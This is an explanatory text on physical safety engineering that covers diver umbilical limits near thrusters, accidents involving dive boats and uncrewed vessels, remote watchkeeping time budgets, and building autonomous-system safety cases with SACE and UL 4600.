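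If the nearest thruster is 30 m from the bell, the working diver's umbilical can be 25 m long and the standby diver's 27 m. The distance to the thruster changes as the bell goes up or down, so each ship needs a diagram showing it at every 10 m of depth. In the following example, the thruster is 6 m below the surface and 18 m to one side of the bell.

| Depth of bell | Distance to thruster | Working diver's umbilical | Standby diver's umbilical |
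|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 18.4 m | 13.4 m | 15.4 m |
| 20 m | 22.8 m | 17.8 m | 19.8 m |
| 30 m | 30.0 m | 25.0 m | 27.0 m |
| 40 m | 38.5 m | 33.5 m | 35.5 m |

Raising the bell can therefore make a safe umbilical length dangerous. If the crew sets the length at 25 m for a bell at 30 m, then lifts the bell to 20 m with the diver still outside, the umbilical can reach the thruster with more than 2 m to spare.

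Some worksites, such as those under a platform's overhang, are too far from the bell for these lengths. The crew can hang a basket from a crane and run the umbilical through it, so that the diver's reach starts from the basket. The length beyond the basket must be at least 5 m less than the distance to the nearest hazard, measured both from the basket and from the bell. Suppose the basket is 15 m from the bell, and the nearest thruster is 40 m from the basket and 30 m from the bell. The limits are 35 m from the basket measurement and 25 m from the bell measurement, so the diver can have at most 25 m beyond the basket. That length must also exceed the 15 m between basket and bell, so that the diver can return directly to the bell in an emergency.

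An umbilical too short to reach the hazard is a stronger safeguard than a monitored separation distance. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) needs a sensor, a controller and a brake to work within a fraction of a second. The short umbilical needs none of these, and it still works if the diver is disoriented, the supervisor is distracted or the ship's computers fail. Its main weaknesses are mistakes that an assessor can look for before the dive, such as a wrong measurement, a restraint that slips or a plan that changes the bell's depth. The assessor should have the crew pull the umbilical tight and measure it from the restraint to the diver's end.

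Thruster guards are a weaker protection. IMCA's ROV guidance calls for secure guards that keep out fingers, umbilicals and equipment. Its guidance on DP ships warns that the guards sometimes fitted to ship thrusters are meant to keep out large items or debris and may not protect divers. The two documents cover different guards, so an assessor who reads "guarded thruster" in a safety case should ask what the guard was designed to stop.

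The distances here come from the 2008 edition of the DP document, D 010. IMCA's *Guidance Document Register* (2026) lists Revision 4.1, from December 2023, as the current edition. The ROV guidance, D 054, was reissued that month as Revision 0.3, but its last technical changes were made in April 2021. A guide to umbilical management, D 078, dates from January 2024. Dive planners should work from the current texts, which IMCA generally makes available only to members. Non-members who have to judge a dive plan should ask the contractor for copies.

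### When the ship starts to lose position

A short umbilical does not protect the diver if the ship moves away. The bell and the thrusters move with the ship, so the distance between them stays the same, but the ship can drag the diver away from the worksite or into steelwork. This happened in the drifting-ship accident described at the start, in which one diver's umbilical snagged and broke.

Diving ships that use dynamic positioning (DP) have a system of status lights. The DP operator, who is responsible for holding the ship in place, sets the alert level, and the diving supervisor directs the divers.

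| Alert | State of the ship | What the divers do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal | Work |
| Yellow | Degraded | Stop work, make it safe if time allows, and move to an agreed safe place |
| Red | Emergency | Return to the bell or basket at once, for recovery as soon as possible |

After a yellow alert, the DP operator consults the supervisor and decides whether the divers can resume work. If the operator cannot give clear advice, the supervisor brings the divers back.

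The yellow alert matters because a red alert may come too late for a diver to get back to the bell. Suppose a diver 25 m from the bell can return at 0.25 m/s, and the ship drifts at 0.5 m/s. The return would take 100 seconds even if the bell stayed still, and in that time the ship would move 50 m, twice the length of the umbilical. A diver who has already moved most of the way back during the yellow alert has a much better chance of reaching the bell in time.

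IMCA considers a total loss of power less likely than a *drive-off*, in which the thrusters push the ship out of position. Investigations of drive-offs often find an operator's error or a faulty position reference. The ship therefore needs three independent references, such as a weighted wire to the seabed, an acoustic beacon and a radio system. If two references disagree, the computer may not be able to identify the faulty one, but a third usually lets it do so. The references must be independent because receivers that use the same signal could all fail together. In shallow water, at least one of the three must be a radio or surface system.

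The ship may move with divers in the water, but only slowly and in small steps. IMCA recommends moving at most 5 to 10 m or turning at most 5 degrees at a time, and never doing both together. All three position references must stay online, and if one needs repositioning, the ship stops.

### Scapa Flow, 2023: a marker that nobody on board saw

On 28 September 2023, the propeller of the dive boat *Karin* killed a 70-year-old recreational diver in Scapa Flow, Orkney. He had made more than 1,000 dives. *Report on the investigation of the fatal contact between the dive workboat* (2025), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, describes the accident in detail.

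He had dived on a wreck with a companion from another boat, *Jean Elaine*. Seventeen divers were in the water, including *Karin*'s group. The pair drifted away from the wreck and sent up an inflatable marker on a line to show boats where they were. They were making their last decompression stop, 3 m down, when *Karin* came towards them at 3.2 knots. The vessel extended 2.7 m below the surface.

The companion saw the boat and dived to 9 m. The other diver had clipped the marker's line to his vest, although UK guidance advises divers to hold the reel in their hand. He could not have got away quickly even if he had seen the boat, and the line may have snagged on the boat and pulled him into the propeller.

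The marker had been up for about 16 minutes. *Jean Elaine*'s deckhand had noticed two markers near *Karin*, but nobody radioed a warning. *Karin*'s raised bow blocked the view from the wheel, hiding the sea surface for about 100 m ahead across a 40-degree arc. The skipper relied on a deckhand at the bow to watch this area, but the deckhand was in the galley making lunch. At 3.2 knots a boat takes about a minute to travel 100 m, so a lookout at the bow would probably have had time to warn the skipper.

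Three months earlier, *Karin*'s propeller had struck one of its own divers on the leg while the skipper was running the boat alone. The diver survived with minor injuries. Investigators concluded from the two accidents that the crew did not always post the lookout. The first strike should have prompted the owner to forbid moving the boat without one. Neither boat had a written risk assessment, and the rules did not require one.

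### What an uncrewed boat would have to detect

MAIB's investigation summary, *Fatal injury to a recreational diver following contact with the motor vessel* (2025), calls for a dedicated lookout near divers and frequent communication between boats. On an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), sensors and software would have to do the lookout's job.

They would first have to detect the marker, since a camera above the water has little chance of seeing a diver 3 m down in time. These markers are about 1.4 m long and, based on their stated circumference of 20 cm, about 6 cm across. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a marker 100 m away is about one pixel wide and, if a metre of it stands above the water, about 18 pixels tall. Waves, glare or spray could easily hide it, so the developer would have to measure the miss rate at sea.

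The software would also have to treat the marker as a sign that several people may be nearby. The companion was circling with no marker of his own, so a boat steering just clear of the marker could have killed him instead. The diver in the June accident had no marker up either. He was trying to descend from the surface beside the hull and drifted towards the stern as the boat moved. The sensors therefore need to cover the water all round the hull, including close to the propeller, and the propeller should not turn until they show that the water there is clear.

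A boat may also strike someone without any obvious sign. *Karin*'s skipper and deckhand noticed nothing. After a possible contact, a USV should stop its propeller and alert a person on shore, and it should not resume its route just because the water ahead looks clear.

Keeping the boat away from dive sites would be safer than relying on this detection. The harbour authority at Scapa Flow could allocate time slots to dive boats, but none were in force that day. *Karin* also had no diving permit for September, and the harbour's traffic service let it proceed anyway. A USV's controller could enforce a closed area more reliably, but only if someone enters the locations where people are diving. The closed area also needs a margin for divers who drift, as this pair did for more than 100 m.

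### Vehicles with neither tether nor pilot

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries its own power and steers itself. Most AUVs work far from people, but researchers are now building some to accompany divers. *Design and Development of the MeCO Open-Source Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Widhalm, Ohnsted and colleagues, 2025) describes one that weighs about 24 kg and has five thrusters. A diver controls it with hand gestures or printed tags, and it replies through screens, coloured lights and sound. The team tested it in pools, in lakes and in the sea off Barbados.

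Removing the tether leaves one less line to snag the diver, but the supervisor loses the direct link for stopping the vehicle. If the AUV misreads a gesture, the diver may have no other way to stop it. MeCO can also run with a detachable data tether, which could restore the supervisor's control but would also bring back the snagging hazard.

An AUV of this size is unlikely to crush anyone, but its thrusters could move a diver. Kutzke and Sattar strapped a robot with two small thrusters to divers' air tanks to steer the divers by touch. In tests with eight divers, about 10% of full thrust was enough to direct their movement. If a diver's equipment snags on an AUV, similar thrusters could pull the diver off course or upwards through a decompression stop.

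Switching off an AUV's thrusters can also endanger a diver. An AUV that floats up after a fault is easier to recover, but it could lift a diver who is caught on it. IMCA recommends making large ROVs slightly heavier than water so that they cannot carry a diver out of the permitted depth range. Doing the same with a companion AUV would increase the chance of losing the vehicle.

### How well can an AUV recognise a diver?

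*Semantically-Aware Diver Activity Recognition Framework for Effective Underwater Multi-Human-Robot Collaboration* (Enan and Sattar, 2026) describes a network trained to tell six situations apart, such as a busy diver, an available diver and two divers communicating. The paper's dataset, UDA, has 2,640 images in which every diver, robot and relevant object is outlined. The network correctly classified 73.33% of 30 other video clips, five for each situation.

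That is 22 clips out of 30. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 86%. The best of the five older methods retrained for comparison got 20 right, only two fewer. The network did worst at recognising when a diver is busy and when a diver and robot are communicating, which look alike in a short clip. A vehicle that confuses them might approach a diver who is concentrating on a dangerous task.

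The clips came from a pool with controlled lighting and visibility, and Enan and Sattar acknowledge that open water may be much harder. The network also analyses about three seconds of video at a time, so an AUV moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 1.5 m while collecting its first clip.

This test's 73.33% result measures how well the network recognized divers' activities, not whether it could detect that a diver was present. A network could name activities well in clips of divers and still miss a diver half hidden by silt. A protective stop depends on detection, so a developer needs a separate miss rate for detection, broken down by distance, visibility, posture and equipment.

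Measuring the distance to a diver is a further problem. Kutzke and Sattar's robot used cameras to estimate its distance from a printed target, and the estimates were sometimes unstable by more than 4 m, which exceeds the entire 4 m clearance around a work ROV. The cameras' useful range was also only about 1.5 m, too short to enforce that clearance. The team deliberately used an established, simple method, and stereo cameras may do better.

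None of these systems has a stated rate of dangerous failures, and their developers do not present them as safety functions. It would take about three million hours of use without a dangerous miss to show, from use alone, that one of them met PL d. The 30 test clips total about 90 seconds. For now, activity recognition may help an AUV decide when to offer a diver a tool, but other measures have to keep the diver safe.

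### No standard for untethered vehicles beside divers

There appears to be no published standard for AUVs that work close to divers. The nearest is ISO 20682, *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (February 2026), which covers the risk and reliability of AUVs and includes a clause on safety cases, but none of its headings mentions divers. It classes underwater exploration as an extreme environment partly because the environment is "unoccupied by humans". In one of its examples, the control planes that steer an AUV have a 2% chance of failing to move, a risk an operator may accept over empty seabed but not beside a diver.

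IMCA's *AUV audit guidance document* (2021) promotes a common approach to auditing these vehicles and their support systems, but its contents list has no heading on divers either. A company that wants to use an AUV near divers therefore has to adapt the ROV guidance and justify each change. The company should fit thruster guards, limit the thrust, and give the diving supervisor a tested way to stop the vehicle from the surface. Divers should also stay at least 4 m from the AUV unless the task requires it to come closer.

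## Accidents with uncrewed surface vessels

Harbour authorities can close a dive site to uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), but most of the water where USVs operate is open to everyone. The people at risk there are mainly aboard other boats and may not know a USV is nearby. In the two best-documented collisions, a crewed boat ran into the USV.

### Lake Erie, August 2024

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a SeaTrac SP-48 belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, was working on Lake Erie, about 5 nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The craft is 4.8 m long and shaped like a surfboard. Only about 30 cm of its hull showed above the water, and the waves were about 90 cm high.

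Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, summarises the NTSB's October 2026 report on the collision. The uncrewed vessel was in "adapted hold" mode, which automatically returned it to preset waypoints if it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (46 m). It could not assess or avoid nearby traffic. A pilot ashore was monitoring it passively. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), the pilot was working from home and the vessel's navigation cameras were off.

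At about 7:12 p.m., a 45-foot (14 m) pleasure boat ran over the craft at about 20 knots. The boat heeled sharply and threw its operator to the deck, but he got up and pulled the throttles back to stop. He had minor injuries. The boat suffered about $100,000 in damage, and the $186,000 research craft was a total loss.

The boat operator in the Lake Erie accident had six decades of boating experience but never saw what he hit. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that his radar mast was folded down and that he was not monitoring his radio or chartplotter. The boat also had no automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's identity and position by radio and displays those of others. The rules did not require this equipment on a boat of that size.

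Accounts of the NTSB report differ on whether electronics would have helped. The Maritime Executive states that AIS would have revealed the craft's position, while Schuler reports that the radar and AIS typical of pleasure boats in the area were unlikely to detect it. A boat needs a receiver to pick up an AIS broadcast, and the craft's fibreglass hull probably reflected little radar.

The operator's eyesight was the only remaining means of detection. At 500 m, 30 cm of hull is only about twice the height of the smallest detail a person with normal sight can make out, and the waves would often have hidden it. At 20 knots, the boat covered those 500 m in 49 seconds.

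The NTSB concluded that the craft was too hard to see, hear or detect electronically for an area that pleasure boats use regularly. It also found the monitoring insufficient. It made six recommendations:

| Addressee | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance |
| | Write those standards into federal regulations |
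| NOAA | Require its craft to be visible enough to other boaters where they operate |
| | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| | Match remote monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac | Make the SP-48 easier to see, as far as practicable |

For the detection test, NOAA should use helmsmen who have not been told what to look for, because a helmsman who knows that a low craft is somewhere ahead will spot it much sooner than one who expects open water. The helmsmen should steer the kinds of boat that use the area, and NOAA should record the distance at which each helmsman first reacts.

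### The wind farm, September 2025

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the 22.4 m crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was heading for a turbine in a wind farm 25 nautical miles off Felixstowe, England, with six people aboard. It collided with *X18*, a 4.58 m uncrewed craft carrying out an underwater survey. Nobody was hurt. *Iceni Legend* took in water through its damaged port bow but returned to port without help. *X18* sank, and its wreckage is still on the seabed.

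MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) establishes these facts and that the weather was clear with a half-metre swell, but it does not give a cause. MAIB has finished investigating and is preparing a draft report, which the parties will have 30 days to comment on. The final report did not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

A confidential report to CHIRP, a British programme that collects accounts of marine incidents, almost certainly describes the same accident, although it names neither vessel. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* says that the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew did not see the low craft. CHIRP treats this as the main cause and asks whether the crew was also watching the radar and AIS.

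Sun glare is a plausible explanation, but it needs checking. MAIB describes the sun as low, yet just after midday in mid-September it would have been almost 40 degrees above the horizon there. Glare off the water is still possible at that height, but its strength would depend on the waves and the vessel's heading.

CHIRP's account also concentrates on the crewed vessel and does not cover what *X18*'s remote operator saw or did, which matters just as much. The damage to *Iceni Legend*'s port bow and *X18*'s starboard side fits a crossing in which *X18* had the other vessel to starboard. In an ordinary crossing under power, *X18* would then have had to give way, but a vessel whose survey work restricts its movements has priority if it shows the right signals. The final report may settle which rule applied.

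### A crowded harbour and a boat under tow

CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel* describes a USV and its support vessel leaving a fuelling jetty as many yachts entered the harbour. The yachts surrounded both vessels, and neither could manoeuvre safely. USVs are commonly escorted as a precaution, but this escort was caught in the same traffic. By then, stopping was also a poor safe state, because a stationary craft obstructs a narrow channel. The vessels should have waited at the jetty, and CHIRP advises seafarers not to move if the situation is unclear.

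Two incidents in US Navy tests off California in 2025 involved faster craft. Jeans reported for Reuters on 20 August that one drone boat stalled during a July test and another smashed into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Nobody was aboard either boat. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but he was rescued.

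DefenseScoop reported what appears to be the same capsize, which happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor. The Navy stopped the test early and urgently asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help.

The drone boat's engine could produce thrust while a person was at the other end of the towline, whatever made the boat accelerate. A technician inside a robot cell would use lockout to prevent unexpected movement. A towing crew needs an equivalent, such as a switch on the craft that physically disconnects the propulsion, and someone should test it before attaching the line. The hazard list for a USV should have separate rows for towing, launching, refuelling and recovery, because people are closest to the craft during these tasks.

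### Being seen as well as seeing

The robot arms and vehicles in earlier sections protect people mainly by detecting them and stopping, but at sea, stopping may not prevent a collision. The Lake Erie craft was holding its position when the boat hit it, and the stalled Navy boat was idling. A stationary USV depends on other vessels to avoid it, which they can do only if their operators know it is there. The person at the wheel may be unable to see what is directly ahead, as in the *Karin* death.

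Crewed boats have this problem too. In *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*, the NTSB urged owners of small boats to fit a radar reflector or an AIS transponder. A USV should have both, along with a tall, brightly coloured mast, lights and a horn. The SP-48 had no way of sounding a warning. A horn alone is not enough, because people on a boat doing 20 knots may not hear it over the engines.

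Some newer craft are better equipped. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) planned to use surface drones on the Great Lakes from May to October 2026. It described them as highly visible, monitored by people around the clock, and equipped with radar, cameras and collision-avoidance software. An assessor would still need to know how often these systems fail to detect small boats.

### When a remote watcher counts as a safety function

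If a USV cannot avoid traffic by itself, the person watching it from shore performs a safety function. The time budget for that function has to allow for the picture to reach the shore, the person to react, and the command to travel back.

Suppose a boat heads straight for a stationary USV at 20 knots (10.3 m/s). This is the *closing speed*, the rate at which the gap between them shrinks. The remote operator can see the boat on camera and has to move the USV 20 m to get it out of the boat's path. The times below are illustrative.

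| Stage | Active watch | A glance every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 1 s | 1 s |
| Operator next looks at the screen | up to 10 s | up to 300 s |
| Operator recognises the danger and decides | 15 s | 15 s |
| Command reaches the craft | 1 s | 1 s |
| Craft moves 20 m at an average of 1 m/s | 20 s | 20 s |
| **Total** | **47 s** | **337 s** |
| **Distance the boat covers** | **0.48 km** | **3.47 km** |

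An operator keeping an active watch must be able to recognise the boat at 480 m. With the same camera as in the dive-marker example, a boat 4 m wide would be about 15 pixels across at that distance, which is small but perhaps enough. An operator who seldom looks would have to recognise it at 3.47 km, where it would be only about 2 pixels across, so a better camera cannot easily make up for infrequent looking. On Lake Erie the cameras were off, so even constant attention would not have shown the pilot the boat.

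Other changes to the example also use up distance quickly:

- If the link takes 5 seconds in each direction instead of 1, the boat covers another 82 m.
- If the USV is itself moving towards the boat at 4 knots, the closing speed is 24 knots and the required distance rises to 580 m.
- If the operator divides the same attention among four craft, each gets a look every 40 seconds and the distance rises to almost 800 m.

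According to CHIRP, a remote operator in the UK may control only one vessel at a time, although a master may be responsible for several.

An automatic alarm could shorten the longest stage by prompting the operator to look. An alarm that relied on AIS alone would not have detected the boat on Lake Erie, so it also needs radar or camera detection, as well as a watchdog to detect a frozen picture. When the link fails, the craft should at least turn on its lights and sound signals, and it may need to leave a busy route instead of waiting there.

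The operator's company can measure how often the person on watch responds too late by sending boats towards the USV unannounced, including late in a shift. Sixty such approaches without a late response would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in twenty responses are too late. That is far short of PL d, so a remote watcher should be a backup to automatic collision avoidance wherever traffic is regular.

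### Can someone ashore keep a proper lookout?

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions. The inland rules that apply on Lake Erie have the same requirement, and neither rule exempts uncrewed vessels.

Some people conclude that uncrewed vessels break the rule requiring a proper lookout whenever they are under way, an argument made in a Coast Guard officer's study that Swanson describes. Others argue that the rule does not specify where the person must be, so someone ashore can keep a proper lookout with good enough cameras and microphones. Regulators are moving towards the second view. But that view does not justify the arrangement on Lake Erie, where the NTSB found that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring left the craft without a proper lookout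 in practice.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), allows remote operators to keep watch from a shore centre, but the ship must still comply with the collision regulations and have a human master. Watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep operators attentive, and operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take over.

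The code doesn't put a number on "ample time", so a company has to work it out with a budget like the one above. It does account for workload. If a centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the original approval. The code also calls for a predefined safe state, which it terms a *fallback state*, that avoids harm to people and other ships.

The code's opening paragraph on risk assessment mentions risks to the ship, the people on board and the environment, but not to people in other boats or in the water. Later paragraphs do mention human life and other ships. When a vessel has nobody aboard, the people at risk are those around it, so an assessor should check that the hazard list starts with them.

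The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to take force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable, but the code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It would therefore not have bound the NOAA craft, *X18* or the Navy's drone boats, even if mandatory.

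For smaller craft, the UK has the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Workboat Code Edition 3*, which has applied to new workboats since 13 December 2023. Existing workboats have until their next renewal examination or 13 December 2026, whichever is later, to comply. The code's annex on remotely operated vessels covers connectivity, navigation, collision rules and risk assessment, according to Riviera's *Updated workboat code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels*.

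Under that annex, remote operators must meet the training and certification requirements for crewed vessels, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703*. Those requirements are a sensible minimum, but they were not written for someone who has to judge distance from a delayed picture. The agency was still developing national standards for remote operators when it issued the notice in October 2024.

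The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1* (2026) explains a conditional exemption from certification for remotely operated vessels at least 2.5 m but less than 4.5 m long. *X18* was 8 cm too long to qualify. Small craft do less damage in a collision but are harder to see, so length is only a rough guide to the risk.

The United States has no equivalent code. The Coast Guard drafted a circular on best practices in 2020 and began drafting a broader policy in 2021, but had published neither when the NTSB issued its report. Meanwhile, the Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* gives its staff guidance on making risk-based decisions about these craft.

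### How little the accident record covers

These few cases cannot establish how dangerous USVs are. Only the Lake Erie collision has a published final report from an independent investigator. CHIRP's accounts are anonymous, and the Navy incidents became known mainly because people spoke to reporters. Other military trials may have gone wrong without becoming public.

There is also no public count of operating hours, so, as with the workplace injury records, nobody can calculate an accident rate. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that local Coast Guard commanders had received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024. That gives only a rough idea of activity, because a request might cover anything from an afternoon's trial to a whole season.

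The mild injuries so far are weak evidence too. In both collisions above, the people were aboard a much larger boat that ran into a small craft. A swimmer or kayaker would not have that protection. At 4 knots, a craft with *X18*'s mass of 840 kg has about 1,800 joules of kinetic energy, and its propeller may be more dangerous than the impact.

Swimmers are also at least as hard to detect as the SP-48 was. A swimmer's head is less than 30 cm tall and reflects little radar, and swimmers carry no AIS. None of these cases tested whether a USV could detect a swimmer in time, and the evidence on divers is hardly better. The operator should therefore keep the craft away from bathing areas as well as dive sites.

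## Writing the safety case and judging it

The writer of a safety case has to explain why the braking tests, certificates and hazard lists justify the conclusion that the machine is safe enough, and someone else has to look for flaws in that explanation.

### The parts of an argument

Suppose a warehouse team wants to show that a driverless vehicle brakes well enough. Its argument has five parts:

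- The *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false: "With its heaviest load, the vehicle stops within 0.99 m once the brakes take hold."
- The *evidence* is ten measured stops, the longest of them 0.92 m.
- The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The technicians used the heaviest load on the most slippery stretch of floor, so other stops should be shorter.
- An *assumption* is something the team relies on without having shown it, such as a dry floor.
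- A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. Here, a cleaning machine wets the floor every night.

These arguments support a conclusion but do not prove it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) calls an argument valid if accepting its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The braking argument is valid, but it is unsound when the floor is wet.

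Many teams diagram their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses boxes for claims and evidence and arrows to connect them. An arrow shows only that the author thinks the evidence supports the claim.

### The eight stages of SACE

SACE is the University of York's method for building such a case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. Each stage ends with part of the argument being built from a template. The last column gives an example for the warehouse vehicle.

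| Stage | Main products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Definitions of what the machine does by itself, where, and in which situations | One named aisle, dry floor, trained pickers |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analysis of the machine's decisions; list of dangerous situations | A picker crouches ahead and the vehicle keeps its speed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole machine; tighter limits for when something is wrong | The vehicle stops before a person can reach it |
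| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each part, traced back to stage 3 | The brakes receive the command within 0.2 seconds |
| 5. Design | The design, the reasons for it and an independent review | A scanner that works without the route planner |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Analysis of how this design could fail; countermeasures | A reflector distorts the scanner's measurements, so the field is longer |
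| 7. Operation outside the context | Ways to recognise the boundary; a plan for crossing it | The vehicle strays onto a wet dock, stops and calls for help |
| 8. Verification | Test strategy, plan, log and results | Loaded braking tests on the aisle's own floor |

The stages overlap, and a finding in one can send the team back to another. For example, if the stage 6 analysis shows that a camera cannot detect glass walls, the team may have to add a sensor or exclude buildings with glass walls.

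In stage 2, the team compares the machine's actual surroundings with its internal representation of them at each decision. If an object blocks a robot's path but is missing from that representation, the robot will hit the object if it carries on. The method also identifies needless caution. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout because it falsely detects a cyclist may be hit from behind.

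Stage 7 matters because a machine often cannot measure the limits of its operating context directly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that is safe only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car can use the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a substitute measure, as long as that setting comes on before the rain reaches the limit. Handing over to a person at the boundary is not always safe, because drivers in experiments cited by the guidance took around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking control.

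SACE covers only the work before a machine goes into service, and only one machine at a time. Trained components need separate guidance. Hawkins and colleagues also leave others to define "sufficiently safe", which is often the hardest part. They report that when the UK Law Commission offered the public three standards for automated cars, such as being safer than the average driver, none won a majority.

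### How UL 4600 differs

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, prescribes the topics that a safety case must address but leaves the design to the developer, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Wagner and Carlan describe its prompts as questions of the form "Have you considered this?" SACE gives a team an order of work, while UL 4600 is more useful for finding what a draft has left out, so a team can use both.

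The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) had long lists of prompts for light road vehicles but did not specifically try to provide them for other machines. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports. A warehouse team can use many of the prompts but has to add its own, for example about raised forks.

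According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessor checking a safety case for conformity to UL 4600 may mainly audit whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts assess its technical substance. The developer does not have to publish the case, and the assessment report does not reveal its contents. A buyer should therefore ask to see the case and find out whether anyone outside the company has judged the engineering.

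### One argument written out

The warehouse team starts with the claim that a vehicle in this mixed aisle will not strike a walking person at harmful speed. The team must define the terms of this claim before anyone can test it.

"This aisle" is 60 m long, in one named building, with continuous racks on both sides and a dry concrete floor. "Walking" means moving at up to 1.6 m/s. Because the team cannot guarantee that the stopping function will never fail, it defines "will not" as a limit of one dangerous failure of that function per million hours, the upper limit for PL d.

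"Harmful speed" needs a calculation. The vehicle and its load weigh 1,000 kg. With the chest limits from the robot standard, the contact formula permits 0.29 m/s if the person can move away and only 0.03 m/s if a rack traps them. The team therefore treats any movement as harmful, and rewrites the claim:

*In this aisle, the vehicle is at a standstill before anyone ahead of it, walking at up to 1.6 m/s, can reach it. Its stopping function fails dangerously less than once per million hours.*

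The vehicle is the one from the scanner example, with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Its protective field spans the whole aisle, so the vehicle waits for people instead of passing them. With worn brakes, it takes up to 1.52 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 1.29 m and a person walks 2.43 m. Another 0.22 m covers measurement error and people's feet. The total is 3.94 m, so the team sets the field at 4.0 m.

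| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Detection:** the scanner detects anyone standing, crouching or lying up to 4.0 m ahead | PL d certificate; a test object placed across the whole field; trials with pickers in work clothes |
| **Timing:** the brakes receive the stop command within 0.20 seconds | Worst-case times from the handbooks; 100 timed stops; tests with each cable disconnected |
| **Braking:** the vehicle then stops within 0.99 m and 1.32 seconds | Ten stops with the heaviest load on the worst stretch of floor, judged by the longest |
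| **Zone maps:** throughout the aisle, the vehicle keeps to 1.5 m/s, uses the 4.0 m field and never mutes it | Signed review of the map; checksum; a test object at both ends and every drop-off point |
| **Maintenance:** these figures hold between inspections | Monthly loaded brake tests; daily scanner checks; records of vehicles withdrawn from use |

The zone-map claim is there because of accidents like the one in May 2019, when a worker was injured after someone changed the map.

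A list of possible collision causes connects these sub-claims. The vehicle can hit a walking person only if it fails to detect them, reacts too late, brakes too weakly, or uses the wrong speed or field. The first four sub-claims rule out these causes on the day of the tests, and the maintenance claim extends that to the following months. For the failure rate, suppose the scanner and controller each contribute 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and the brakes contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is within PL d, but it covers equipment faults, not mistakes in the map.

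A defeater for this argument is a picker walking round the end of the rack when the vehicle is 1 m away. The picker is already well inside the 4.0 m field when the scanner first detects them, so the vehicle cannot stop in time and the argument fails as written.

The team responds by mounting fixed scanners at both ends of the aisle, which stop a vehicle near the opening when someone approaches. The radio link adds a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, so these scanners have to detect people 4.3 m from the opening. The scanners become part of the safety function, so the team has to add them to the table, test them and include their failure rate in the total.

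One defeater is that the floor may be wet after cleaning. If water halves the deceleration, the 4.0 m field is long enough only at speeds up to 0.9 m/s. Limiting the vehicles to that speed at all times is better than having the cleaners switch them to a slower mode, because the cleaners might forget and the switch would not cover a midday spill. With the limit, a trip down the aisle takes 67 seconds instead of 40.

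The claim does not cover people who run, who need a separate argument or a barrier.

### What injury-free hours can show

Suppose injuries happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The strongest claim that a million injury-free hours can support is therefore a rate of at most three injuries per million hours. The table applies this limit to a site with 20 vehicles that each run 4,800 hours a year.

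| Clean hours | Time needed at this site | 95% upper bound | Injuries at the site at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 | 1 year | 31 per million hours | 3 a year |
| 1 million | 10 years | 3 per million hours | 1 every 3½ years |
| 3 million | 31 years | 1 per million hours | 1 every 10 years |
| 30 million | 313 years | 0.1 per million hours | 1 a century |

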